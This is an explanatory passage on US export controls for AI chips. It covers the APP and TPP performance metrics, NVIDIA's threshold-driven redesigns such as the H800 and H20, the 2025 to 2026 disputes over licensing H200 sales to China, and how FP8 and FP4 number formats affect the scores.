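BIS and its advisers had looked at several alternatives since 1999, from counting processors to adding memory and interconnect bandwidth to the formula. All were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers than CTP did. In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate export controls, agreed to a US and Japanese proposal for a metric called adjusted peak performance (APP). BIS adopted it in April 2006.

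APP counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more. The exporter multiplies each processor's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 if it is a vector processor and by 0.3 if it is not, then adds the results to get the APP in weighted teraFLOPS. BIS chose the weights to reflect roughly what share of peak speed each type of machine reached in practice.

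The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) works through the calculation for more than a dozen machines. One AMD Opteron processor running at 2.6 gigahertz, with two operations per clock cycle, has a peak of 0.0052 teraFLOPS and an APP of 0.00156. A server with four of them has an APP of 0.00624. A cluster of such servers joined by Ethernet has the same APP, however many servers it contains, because BIS did not add up performance across standard networks. Cray's XT3 supercomputer joins its processors with a special network, so all of them count. An XT3 with 4,096 Opterons of the same speed has an APP of 6.39, more than eight times the control threshold of 0.75.

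BIS worked these examples from public information alone to show that an exporter could usually do the same. Calculating CTP had sometimes required secret details of a design, and even with those, the experts disagreed about the answer. The guide notes an exception for programmable chips, whose speed depends on their configuration. For one such machine, the SRC-7, it uses a figure found by experiment.

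APP still applies to computers, alongside TPP for AI chips. AMD (2026) publishes the APP of each of its EPYC server processors so that exporters do not have to calculate it. The fastest, the EPYC 9965, is rated at 5.391, so a single processor now has about seven times the APP at which the 2006 rule began to control an entire computer. The threshold has since risen. It was 29 in 2023, with an increase to 70 pending. AMD does not guarantee that its figures are accurate, so exporters who rely on them still bear the risk of a mistake.

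AMD's list contains no TPP values, but the APP allows a rough estimate. Dividing the EPYC's APP of 5.391 by the weight of 0.3 gives about 18 trillion 64-bit operations per second, and multiplying by 64 gives a TPP of about 1,150, below every threshold in 3A090.a and 3A090.b. A different number format could give a higher TPP. With the same weight, the H100's 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second give it an APP of about 20, which is less than four times the EPYC's, although its TPP is almost fourteen times as high.

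The gap is so much wider under TPP because TPP counts speed on short numbers, which BIS removed from its formula in 2006. The government was then worried about weapons simulations, which need 64-bit precision, and short-number circuits were a cheap extra in home computers. AI models work well with short numbers, so those circuits became the ones to control. APP would be a poor guide to AI chips now, because it scores any processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic as zero, and Del Sozzo and colleagues found that NVIDIA has made 64-bit circuits a lower priority.

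### Ordinary processors above the line

Controls based on TPP also cover some chips that BIS probably did not have in mind. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, checked more than 900 AI chip products against the 2023 rules, including circuit boards and licensed designs as well as finished chips. It searched datasheets and news articles for each product's TPP, performance density and evidence of whether it counted as a data-center chip. It could not calculate the density of some chips because it could not find their die area.

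CSET concentrated on CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. It found that Tesla's D1 and three versions of the Prodigy, made by the start-up Tachyum, may need a full license for export to China. The D1 is unusual among these CPUs because Tesla designed it to train AI models. Another 13 CPUs, all from Intel's Xeon line for data centers, appeared to qualify for the NAC exception.

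BIS's list of examples for 3A090 includes graphics processors and many kinds of specialized chip but not CPUs, although a separate anti-terrorism control does name CPUs. CSET takes the omission as a sign that BIS either did not mean to cover CPUs or did not expect them to become fast enough for some years. Designers have since added matrix multiplication circuits to CPUs, partly because running a model on the CPU avoids the delay of sending data to a separate accelerator. The wording of 3A090 covers any chip that meets the thresholds, so CPUs are not exempt just because the list omits them.

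CPU makers rarely publish performance in trillions of operations per second, so CSET multiplied the operations per core in each clock cycle by the number of cores and the clock speed. BIS had not said which clock speed to use. A data-center CPU might have 64 cores, each able to do 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, and 1,500 square millimeters of silicon. At a guaranteed base speed of 1.9 gigahertz, its TPP is about 1,990 and its density 1.3, so it is uncontrolled. At a boost speed of 2.9 gigahertz, its TPP is about 3,040 and its density 2.0, so it falls under 3A090.b, which covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 if their density is at least 1.6.

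CSET used the boost speed that all cores can reach together where the manufacturer gave one, and the base speed otherwise. The boost speed fits better with BIS's instruction to use the theoretical maximum. CSET did not count the higher speeds that some CPUs can reach if the owner overrides the factory settings.

It is harder to decide whether BIS should exempt CPUs than how to score them. An exemption would give Chinese companies more chips for running AI models, so they could free up their scarce accelerators for training. But CSET expects controls to push Chinese customers toward domestic CPUs, and Intel earned 27 percent of its 2023 revenue in China. CSET also expects American companies to get around the limits fairly easily by disabling the new circuits in the CPUs they sell there. If that is right, the controls would do little to slow China and would give Chinese buyers another reason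 to distrust American suppliers.

### What a peak score leaves out

TPP doesn't account for memory, so the H200 has the same TPP and density as the H100 despite its faster memory. ECCN 3A090 covers fast memory sold separately, but not memory packaged with a chip whose main function is processing. This omission matters more over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the dense FP16 speed of NVIDIA's best data-center chips doubled every 1.43 years, while memory bandwidth took more than three years to double. At those rates, speed increases elevenfold in five years but bandwidth less than threefold, and TPP becomes a worse measure of how quickly a chip can serve a chatbot's users. BIS seems to have recognized the problem when it put a bandwidth limit into its January 2026 rule on sales to China.

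The score also does not reflect how much of the peak a user can reach. CSET points out that the theoretical figure assumes good cooling, no waiting for memory, and operations that never depend on one another's results. The H800 card that Luo and colleagues tested fell well short of its peak under sustained load. Two chips with a TPP of 5,000 could perform very differently in practice if only one has mature software. TPP also treats every design alike, whereas APP at least had separate weights for two types of machine.

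A benchmark would capture much of this, and the government has used benchmarks in export control. The Departments of Defense and Energy ran them in 2004 to help set the APP threshold and weights. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not ask exporters to run one for each sale. In its 2006 guide, BIS called for a rating that was easy to complete, did not depend on software, produced a single number, and could withstand a government audit. It noted that better software alone could double the speed of some applications.

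That last point is a serious problem for any legal test based on measured speed. Companies tune their software to get the best possible MLPerf result, but an exporter would want a low one. It could submit a chip with inefficient software, obtain a favorable classification, and send the customer faster software after the sale. Officials would need their own programmers to find out how fast the chip could run, and would have to repeat the work whenever the software improved. A theoretical peak depends on the hardware, which the seller cannot easily change once the chip has left the factory.

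A designer can also calculate a peak score before the first chip exists, which is useful because a factory needs to know a chip's legal category before shipping it. Scores for different makes of chip can be added together, which would be difficult with benchmark times. Proposals for international limits on AI also need a common unit of this kind. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

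The 2006 guide called APP a "not to exceed" value, and the same description fits TPP. A chip may be slower than its score suggests, but it should not be faster at the arithmetic the score counts. If it is slower, the law restricts a chip less useful than it appears, and an American company may lose a sale for little benefit. Overestimating a chip's performance is safer for an agency whose main fear is letting a powerful chip through, but TPP offers no protection against a chip whose strength lies in its memory or connections.

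## Thresholds, and the chips redesigned to meet them

BIS limits chips by choosing a quantity to measure and setting a threshold for it. Once both are public, a chipmaker can design a chip that falls below the threshold, usually by giving up whatever its customers will miss least. The table covers three chips that NVIDIA redesigned for China, the A100 and H100 they are based on, and the two chips that the January 2026 rule names as examples, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Link speeds exclude the PCIe connection.

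| Chip | Dense FP16 peak, trillion operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth, GB per second | Link to other accelerators, GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 600 |
| A800 (80 GB) | 312 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 2,039 | 400 |
| H100 SXM | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 900 |
| H800 SXM | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | 900 |
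| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 900 |
| MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | not needed at this TPP | 6,000 | 896 |

### Slower links: the A800 and H800

The October 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both the processing score of 4,800 and a data exchange rate of 600 GB per second with other chips. That rate was the total over all of a chip's connections except those to its memory. The data exchange limit made sense because slow links hold back large training runs much more than smaller jobs.

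The A100 reached 600 GB per second through NVLink alone. About a month after the rule came out, NVIDIA was offering Chinese customers the A800, the same chip with NVLink cut to 400 GB per second. PCIe adds 64, for a total of 464. The H800 followed in 2023, with the same memory as the H100 and the same speed in the number formats that AI developers use. Its links, including PCIe, totaled 528 GB per second.

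BIS had picked a quantity that NVIDIA could cut without making the chip much worse. The slower link lengthens a run in proportion to the time the chips spend waiting for it. If an H100 cluster spends 10 percent of its time waiting for NVLink, cutting the link from 900 to 400 GB per second makes that wait 2.25 times as long and the whole run 12.5 percent longer. A developer can make up the loss with about an eighth more chips, or reduce it by having the chips calculate while data is in transit. Traffic between servers goes through separate network cards, which NVIDIA did not slow down. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

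### Less arithmetic: the H20

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect condition, which brought the A800 and H800 under control because they have the same TPP as the A100 and H100. BIS also added a performance density criterion and a lower tier, 3A090.b. A data-center chip falls into that tier with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

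NVIDIA then designed the H20, which has a dense FP16 peak of 148 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by 16 bits gives a TPP of 2,368, and multiplying the FP8 peak of 296 trillion by 8 bits gives the same result. The H20 uses the H100's die of 814 square millimeters, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9. Its TPP is 1.3 percent below 2,400 and its density is below 3.2, so neither tier covers it.

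The density test led NVIDIA to give the H20 a nearly full-size die. With a TPP of 2,368, any die of 740 square millimeters or less would have had a density of at least 3.2, and the chip would have needed a license. The larger die kept the density below that threshold because silicon that NVIDIA has switched off still counts toward the area. Each H20 therefore takes up as much of TSMC's production as an H100 but delivers 15 percent of the arithmetic performance. IFP notes that NVIDIA accepted a lower profit per wafer to sell it.

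This time NVIDIA had to give up something customers valued. But the 2023 thresholds don't cover link speed or memory, so NVIDIA restored NVLink to 900 GB per second and gave the H20 96 GB of memory running at 4 terabytes per second, which is more and faster memory than the H100's.

### Why a slow chip can run models well

When a chip runs a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits per parameter, for one user at a time, memory bandwidth limits the H100 to about 48 tokens per second. The H20 reads the parameters in 17.5 milliseconds, so its limit is 57 tokens per second, about a fifth higher, even though the H100 has almost seven times the H20's arithmetic speed. The H200, with memory bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second, can reach 69.

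The H20's lead disappears when many users share the chip, because each user's token takes another 140 billion operations. In the time it takes to read the parameters once, the H20 can do the arithmetic for about 37 users. With more users than that, its arithmetic speed becomes the limit. The H100 could serve almost 300 users before reaching that limit, but it would usually run out of memory first. The parameters leave it only 10 GB for the key-value cache, the working data that the chip keeps for each conversation, while the H20 has 26 GB left and the H200 has 71 GB. According to IFP, a shortage of cache space limits the H100 on Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the H200 doubles the H100's output on that model.

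Arithmetic speed also matters more when a model processes a prompt than when it generates a response, because the chip can process all the prompt's tokens together. A prompt of 10,000 tokens would take the H100 at least 0.7 seconds and the H20 at least 4.7 seconds. An operator summarizing long documents would notice the difference much more than one whose users ask short questions and want long answers.

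The H20 is poor for training but still usable. A run that would take a thousand H100s five days at peak speed would take a thousand H20s about 33 days, and a company with enough money can shorten the run by buying more H20s. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* describes a July 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary from John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' panel on China. Moolenaar wrote that Tencent had reportedly trained a large model on H20s, and argued that the cluster was probably large enough to count as a supercomputer under the export rules, which restrict the supply of chips for such machines in China.

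### The 2025 decisions on the H20

In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. NVIDIA said the government cited the risk that the chip would end up in a Chinese supercomputer, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025). The government told AMD the same about its MI308. It described the requirement as indefinite.

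BIS imposed this requirement by notifying companies individually and left the thresholds in 3A090 unchanged. NVIDIA told investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. Intel told its Chinese customers that a chip needed a license if it had at least 1,400 GB per second of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB per second of input/output bandwidth, or 1,700 GB per second of the two combined, the Financial Times reported. The combined limit stops a designer from staying just under both of the other limits. The H20 has almost three times the permitted memory bandwidth.

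When BIS sets a limit by letter, the public learns of it only if a recipient talks about it, so a company that received no letter may not know what the limit is. NVIDIA did know, and its next chip for China, the RTX 6000D, used cheaper graphics memory with a bandwidth that Reuters reported as 1,398 GB per second.

The US government changed course in July 2025 and said it would license the H20 and MI308. The first licenses came in August, after NVIDIA and AMD had agreed to pay the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. But IFP reports that Chinese regulators banned imports of the H20 and the RTX 6000D, ostensibly to promote domestic alternatives.

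Moolenaar wanted a threshold slightly ahead of the best chip China can make in quantity, rather than a return to the ban. He objected to comparing the H20 with top American chips, because Chinese buyers compare it with Huawei's chips, and its memory was better than anything Huawei could produce. The threshold would rise as Chinese chips improved, so American companies could compete in China without selling anything Chinese developers could not get at home.

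A moving threshold is difficult to set because it is hard to find out what China can make. Moolenaar's letter expected SMIC to produce 200,000 Ascend 910B processors in 2025, while Epoch AI put Huawei's output of all Ascend chips that year at 800,000, some of which contained dies from TSMC. A moving threshold would also give Huawei's announcements legal weight in Washington. A fixed threshold is easier to administer, but it falls further behind the best chips every year.

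### The January 2026 line

A chip below the 2023 thresholds generally needs no license on performance grounds. A chip above those thresholds but below the January 2026 limits (21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB per second of memory bandwidth) still needs a license for export to China, but the application may be reviewed case by case.

The H200 is about a quarter below each limit. The MI325X is 8 percent below the memory limit and only 0.4 percent below the TPP limit, which suggests that BIS set the limits to fit AMD's chip. By IFP's figures, NVIDIA's B300, from the Blackwell generation, does 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. That gives it a TPP of 60,000, almost three times the limit.

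Under the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security counts traffic to memory both inside and outside the chip's package as memory bandwidth, so moving the memory does not lower the figure. The count excludes traffic to memory that the chip reaches over a link already included in its interconnect bandwidth. The rule sets no limit on interconnect bandwidth, so a designer could in theory shift some memory traffic to such a link, though probably with some loss of speed.

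The volume condition may limit exports more than the thresholds do. It caps a model's exports to China and Macau at 50 percent of its US shipments, so if American customers have received 500,000 chips of a model, up to 250,000 can go to China and Macau. The regulation sets the cap in total TPP, while the Bureau of Industry and Security explains it in shipments, but the two are equivalent for a single model because every chip has the same TPP.

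The count runs from the model's launch to the date of the application. Chips that Americans bought in 2024 therefore still raise the number that can be exported in 2026, even if American buyers have since moved on to newer models. Each model also has its own allowance, so the condition does not cap the total computing power that China can import.

The rule makes redesigning a chip for China much less attractive. NVIDIA hoped to sell the B30A, a chip with about half the B300's performance, in China, and the administration refused to approve it. Its FP8 speed of about 2,500 trillion operations per second would give it a score of 20,000, just under the limit, but its 4-bit speed raises the score to 30,000. NVIDIA could disable the 4-bit circuits. However, a model made only for China would have no American sales, so its export cap, which is half of those sales, would be zero. The requirement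 that a chip already be on sale in the United States would also rule it out.

Before each shipment, a laboratory in the United States has to confirm the declared figures.

### The dispute over sales to China

IFP published the estimates on December 7, 2025, the day before President Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales. They compare the AI computing power that the United States and China would gain from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 exports would reduce the American advantage from between 21 and 49 times to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. (The body of the report puts the low end at 1.3.) The ranges are wide because they depend on how many chips Chinese companies would buy and whether American developers can use the 4-bit speed of NVIDIA's newest chips.

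The drop is so large because China makes few chips of its own. IFP expected Chinese output in 2026 to be 1 to 2 percent of American production, so even modest imports would multiply the Chinese total. The H200 also had about 32 percent more processing power than Huawei's best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, and 50 percent more memory bandwidth. Chinese companies could use H200s to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50 percent more, and IFP assumed the Chinese government would pay up to $15 billion of the cost. Some of the new H200s could displace chips for American customers, because H200s need some of the same memory and factory capacity as Blackwell chips.

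These estimates of harm assume unrestricted sales, but the January rule limits them. The scenarios also assume that Beijing would let Chinese companies buy the chips. IFP thought Beijing would, since China had no equivalent to the H200 and had not restricted it.

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that the controls help Huawei. In his *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, he said the United States is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology. The argument depends on CUDA, the NVIDIA programming platform that most AI developers write for. Moving a large body of programs to another company's chips is slow and expensive, so Chinese developers have little reason to switch as long as they can buy NVIDIA's. If they cannot, Huawei gets their money and their help in finding and fixing the faults in its software.

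The administration makes a similar case. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Huang's best-known number is the size of the Chinese AI market, $50 billion, which he has called effectively closed to American companies. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) points out that NVIDIA has a financial incentive to want that market open. The number indicates how much American companies could earn there, but not how much their sales would slow Huawei, which is the part of the argument that most needs an estimate.

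Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the idea of dependence. "We cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips," he wrote in January 2026. He thinks China will build its own chip industry whatever the United States does, but that this will take many years, during which American chips would help China. Amodei has an interest too, since Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies that are short of chips.

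Much of the disagreement is about whether an imported H200 replaces a Huawei chip or adds to the supply. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* presents the views that sales could make Chinese companies more reliant on American suppliers and that they could fill the gaps in what China can make. If Huawei can sell every chip it produces, an imported H200 adds to the supply. Huawei acknowledged in September 2026 that it could not meet demand, so IFP looks right on this point for now. That could change if Chinese factories expand enough for Huawei to need more customers.

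The software argument is harder to settle. IFP concedes that cutting off all American chips could push China's best programmers toward Huawei, but says Beijing is already pushing them there. It cites reports that the government had DeepSeek work with Huawei's chips, which led to a failed training run. If Beijing will order its leading developers to use worse hardware while NVIDIA's is for sale, continued sales can at most slow the switch to Huawei.

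### What the United States has approved and China has accepted

Soon after Trump's announcement, NVIDIA told Chinese customers that it hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). At the time, Beijing had not approved any of these sales, and officials were considering whether to make companies buy a set ratio of domestic chips with each H200. In late February, The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports* reported that NVIDIA had a license for a small number and had earned no revenue from it.

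The terms gave Beijing another reason for caution. The US government takes 25 percent of the sales, which it can legally collect only if the chips pass through American territory. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reported that the Chinese government worried about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips. By May, ten Chinese companies had American permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any, and some had backed out after guidance from their own government.

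In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the license records for December 2025 to May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. That is more chips than Epoch AI estimates Huawei produced in all of 2025. Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* lists 75,000 H200s each for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and similar numbers of AMD chips for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. AMD also had approval to sell 75,000 to the ride-hailing company DiDi.

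Critics objected most to the buyers. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies and account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, questioned whether the Commerce Department had done a serious national security review. The department replied that the January rule adds significant security requirements.

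An approval only sets an upper limit on shipments. AMD's approvals for ByteDance, Tencent and DiDi total about 225,000 chips, but under the 50 percent condition AMD could ship them all only if American customers had received 450,000 MI325Xs. The committee's records list the orders as not shipped.

Deliveries began in the summer and stayed small. Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described first deliveries of about 10,000 chips each to ByteDance and Tencent. By then China had set up its own case-by-case approvals, and the two companies had to keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy outside the mainland.

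About 600,000 NVIDIA H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November, according to two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. NVIDIA reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the three months to October. At a plausible price of $30,000 a chip, that would pay for 80,000 H200s, which is much closer to the number delivered than to the number in storage. Either the estimate of 600,000 is too high or NVIDIA had not recorded most of those chips as sales to China in that quarter.

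Demand for the H200 was strong in China. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. But in July the news site The Information had reported that Beijing might let in fewer than 200,000 H200s in total. Beijing wanted companies to use them for training and to favor Chinese chips for running models.

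If Beijing keeps to that plan, it will import American chips for the work its own chips do worst and reserve the rest of the market for domestic suppliers. That is close to what Amodei predicted, and it gives NVIDIA little of the lasting influence Huang hopes for. But the plan supports one part of Huang's case, since Beijing evidently believes that unlimited imports would hold back its chipmakers. IFP's worst scenarios did not happen in 2026, mainly because of a Chinese decision that IFP had not expected.

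ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, weaker graphics cards that comply with the export rules. That is more than three times the number of AI chips that BIS approved under the January policy through May. The cards have a combined list price of over $35 billion, or less than $12,000 each.

On November 17 NVIDIA said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips such as the H200 to China. It gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue from China.

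Congress may now take some of these decisions away from BIS. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on December 3 the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Trump already opposes those sales, so the ban would change little at first. But The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that the act would also give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules, which could make it harder for a later administration to loosen them. As of December 4, Congress had not passed the defense bill.

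## FP8 and other number formats

US export rules do not control the FP8 format. It is a convention for writing a number in 8 bits, and its designers have published it in full, so chip designers in China can use it as freely as those in the US. The rules control chips that do arithmetic fast in any format, and they may also control unpublished know-how for building such chips.

Number formats still affect the controls because a chip's TPP depends on the bit length of the numbers it multiplies. A developer who is short of chips can also do more computation on each one by using shorter numbers, as DeepSeek tried to do with NVIDIA's H800.

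### How a chip stores a number in 8 bits

Like a number in scientific notation, a floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a mantissa that holds its digits. The chip uses powers of two instead of powers of ten. For most numbers, the value is:

value = ± 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M ÷ 2^m)

E is the exponent bits read as a whole number, M is the mantissa bits read as a whole number, and m is the number of mantissa bits. The bias is a constant that allows negative exponents. The 1 in the formula isn't stored, because the leading digit of a binary number in this notation is always 1 except in the very smallest numbers, for which E is zero.

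Eight bits are too few for both a wide range and fine steps. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022), in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*, therefore proposed two encodings. The team came from NVIDIA, Intel and the British chip designer Arm. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, and E5M2 has five and two. The table compares them with FP16:

| | E4M3 | E5M2 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|
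| Exponent bits | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Mantissa bits | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Bias | 7 | 15 | 15 |
| Largest number | 448 | 57,344 | 65,504 |
| Smallest number above zero | about 0.002 | about 0.000015 | about 0.00000006 |
| Stored value of 0.7 | 0.6875 | 0.75 | 0.7002 |
| Rounding error | 1.8% | 7.1% | 0.03% |

To encode 0.7, a chip first writes it as 1.4 × 2⁻¹. In E4M3, the exponent field is −1 + 7 = 6, or 0110 in binary. The three-bit mantissa stores the fraction 0.4 in eighths, and 0.4 is 3.2 eighths, which rounds to 3, or 011. The stored bits, sign first, are 0 0110 011, which represent 1.375 × 0.5 = 0.6875. In E5M2, the exponent field is 14, or 01110. The two-bit mantissa stores the fraction in quarters, and 0.4 is 1.6 quarters, which rounds to 2, or 10. The stored bits are 0 01110 10, which represent 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

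E5M2 handles very large and very small numbers better than E4M3. It stores 1,000 as 1,024 and 0.0001 as about 0.000107. In E4M3, 1,000 is out of range and 0.0001 becomes zero.

E4M3's designers widened its narrow range by departing from the usual convention, which reserves the highest exponent for infinity and for "not a number", the result of impossible calculations such as zero divided by zero. They left out infinity and kept only one pattern, with either sign, for "not a number". This freed seven more values and raised the format's maximum from 240 to 448.

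### Speed and scaling

Halving the length of the numbers lets a chip move twice as many along the same wires and keep twice as many in the same memory. The multiplication circuits shrink by more than half, because their size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Counting the leading 1, an FP16 mantissa has 11 digits and an E4M3 mantissa has four, so an E4M3 multiplier combines 16 pairs of digits instead of the 121 needed for FP16. Other circuits, such as those that add the products, shrink less. Designers usually double the speed each time they halve the length, as NVIDIA did with FP8 on the H100.

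A model can tolerate the rounding because each result is a sum of thousands of products whose errors partly cancel out. The narrow range is a bigger problem. Training software uses gradients to determine how to change each parameter, but gradients are often so small that they can become zero, which loses that information.

Scaling solves most of this problem. Suppose the largest value in a table is 0.002. Without scaling, E4M3 rounds every value below about 0.001 to zero. The software can multiply the whole table by 224,000, which raises the largest value to 448. A value of 0.0001 becomes 22.4, which E4M3 stores as 22. After the matrix multiplication, the software divides the result by 224,000, so the original 0.0001 is treated as about 0.000098, an error of 1.8 percent rather than 100 percent.

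Micikevicius and colleagues recommended E4M3 for parameters and activations (the intermediate results a model computes from its input) and E5M2 for gradients. They trained models with up to 175 billion parameters without changing any other settings. They reported that, three-quarters of the way through training, the largest model had a perplexity of 6.68, compared with 6.65 for the 16-bit version. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. Their image models also matched the 16-bit results, except for one small model designed for phones.

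They also tried using one fixed setting for every table in a trained 1.3-billion-parameter model. This worked when only the inputs to matrix multiplications were in FP8, but perplexity rose from 10.19 to at least 12.59 when they also converted the values that bypass those multiplications. Using a separate scaling factor for each table solved the problem.

These experiments only simulated FP8. The team rounded the numbers to values that FP8 can hold, then did the arithmetic in a longer format. The results show that models tolerate the rounding, but the experiments did not test a real chip's FP8 circuits, which later gave DeepSeek trouble.

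### What is public and what is not

In June 2023 the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open designs for data centers, approved FP8 as a standard. *OCP 8-bit Floating Point Specification (OFP8)* (Micikevicius, Oberman et al., 2023) gives the values of the bit patterns and the rules for rounding longer numbers. AMD, Arm, Google, Intel, Meta and NVIDIA contributed the text under an open license so that developers could train a model on one company's hardware and run it on another's.

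The FP8 standard is published information, which the EAR generally do not control. A chip also does not need a license just because it supports FP8. The H20, for example, supports FP8 but is below every threshold in ECCN 3A090.

NVIDIA could hardly have kept the FP8 encoding secret. It has only 256 bit patterns, so anyone with an H100 could convert each one to a longer format and record the results in an afternoon.

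The FP8 standard does not cover how to do arithmetic on FP8 numbers or how to choose scaling factors. An unpublished circuit design for multiplying FP8 numbers quickly can count as technology under the EAR. For technology related to 3A090 chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers exporters to ECCN 3E001.

### Why the score multiplies by bit length

Because TPP multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits, switching off FP8 on the H100 would only lower its score from 15,832 to 15,824. A maker therefore gains nothing by quoting a different format or removing one. If BIS had counted only operations per second, the H100 would have scored 1,979 because of its FP8 speed, and NVIDIA could have halved that score by switching FP8 off, with no loss to customers who train at 16 bits.

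This works only because BIS now counts the bit length of the inputs. According to *Back to Bits* (2025), which proposes an information-theoretic measure of computer performance, the 2022 rule counted inputs or outputs, whichever were longer. The H100 can add up both FP8 and FP16 products in 32 bits. On a literal reading of the 2022 text, it would have scored about 63,300 at FP8 and 31,600 at FP16, counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations. Removing FP8 would therefore have halved the score.

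License applications also use a single score. Under the EAR text that CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, applicants must state the total TPP of each AI item they want to export, calculated under the technical notes to 3A090. They do not have to say which format their customer will use.

### Chips that are unusually fast at 4 bits

The weighting gives different formats the same score as long as halving the bit length doubles the speed. NVIDIA's first Blackwell chips fit this pattern. IFP put the FP8 speed of the processors in NVIDIA's GB200 systems at 5,000 trillion operations per second, and *Four Over Six* (2025), a paper on 4-bit formats, describes FP8 as half as fast as FP4 on the B200. That implies 10,000 trillion operations per second at FP4, so the score is 40,000 in either format.

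Blackwell Ultra, the later version in the B300, breaks the pattern. Its FP8 speed should be about 5,000 trillion operations per second, twice that of the B30A, but its FP4 speed is three times as high:

- FP8: 5,000 × 8 = 40,000
- FP4: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000

The higher score counts under the law, so the B300's score is 50 percent higher than it would be based on FP8 speed alone. Slowing the FP4 circuits to twice the FP8 speed would lower the score by a third without affecting customers who train in FP8.

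The score of 60,000 may overstate the chip, depending on who uses FP4. In December 2025, IFP knew of no leading AI company that trained large models in a way that benefited from Blackwell's FP4 speed. *Four Over Six* warned that FP4 training becomes pointless if the extra work to keep it accurate takes too long, since FP8 is much more accurate and takes only twice as long on a B200. On a B300, FP8 takes about three times as long as FP4, which leaves more time for that extra work. Researchers have continued to work on FP4 training in 2026, so the higher score may become fair.

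The choice of number format also affects comparisons between chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300's TPP is 3.54 times the H200's, which implies a TPP of about 56,000 and an FP4 speed of about 14,000 teraflops. At FP8, the B300 is only about 2.5 times as fast as the H200. They also criticize "Huang's law", NVIDIA's account of its own progress, for comparing the 4-bit speed of new chips with the 16-bit speed of old ones. Weighting speed by bit length, as TPP does, removes most but not all of that distortion.

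### Numbers that share a scale factor

FP4 usually has one sign bit, two exponent bits and one mantissa bit, which allows eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. A single scaling factor for a whole table would be far too coarse, so chips divide the table into short blocks and give each block its own factor. *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification* (Darvish Rouhani, 2023) sets out an open standard for such formats.

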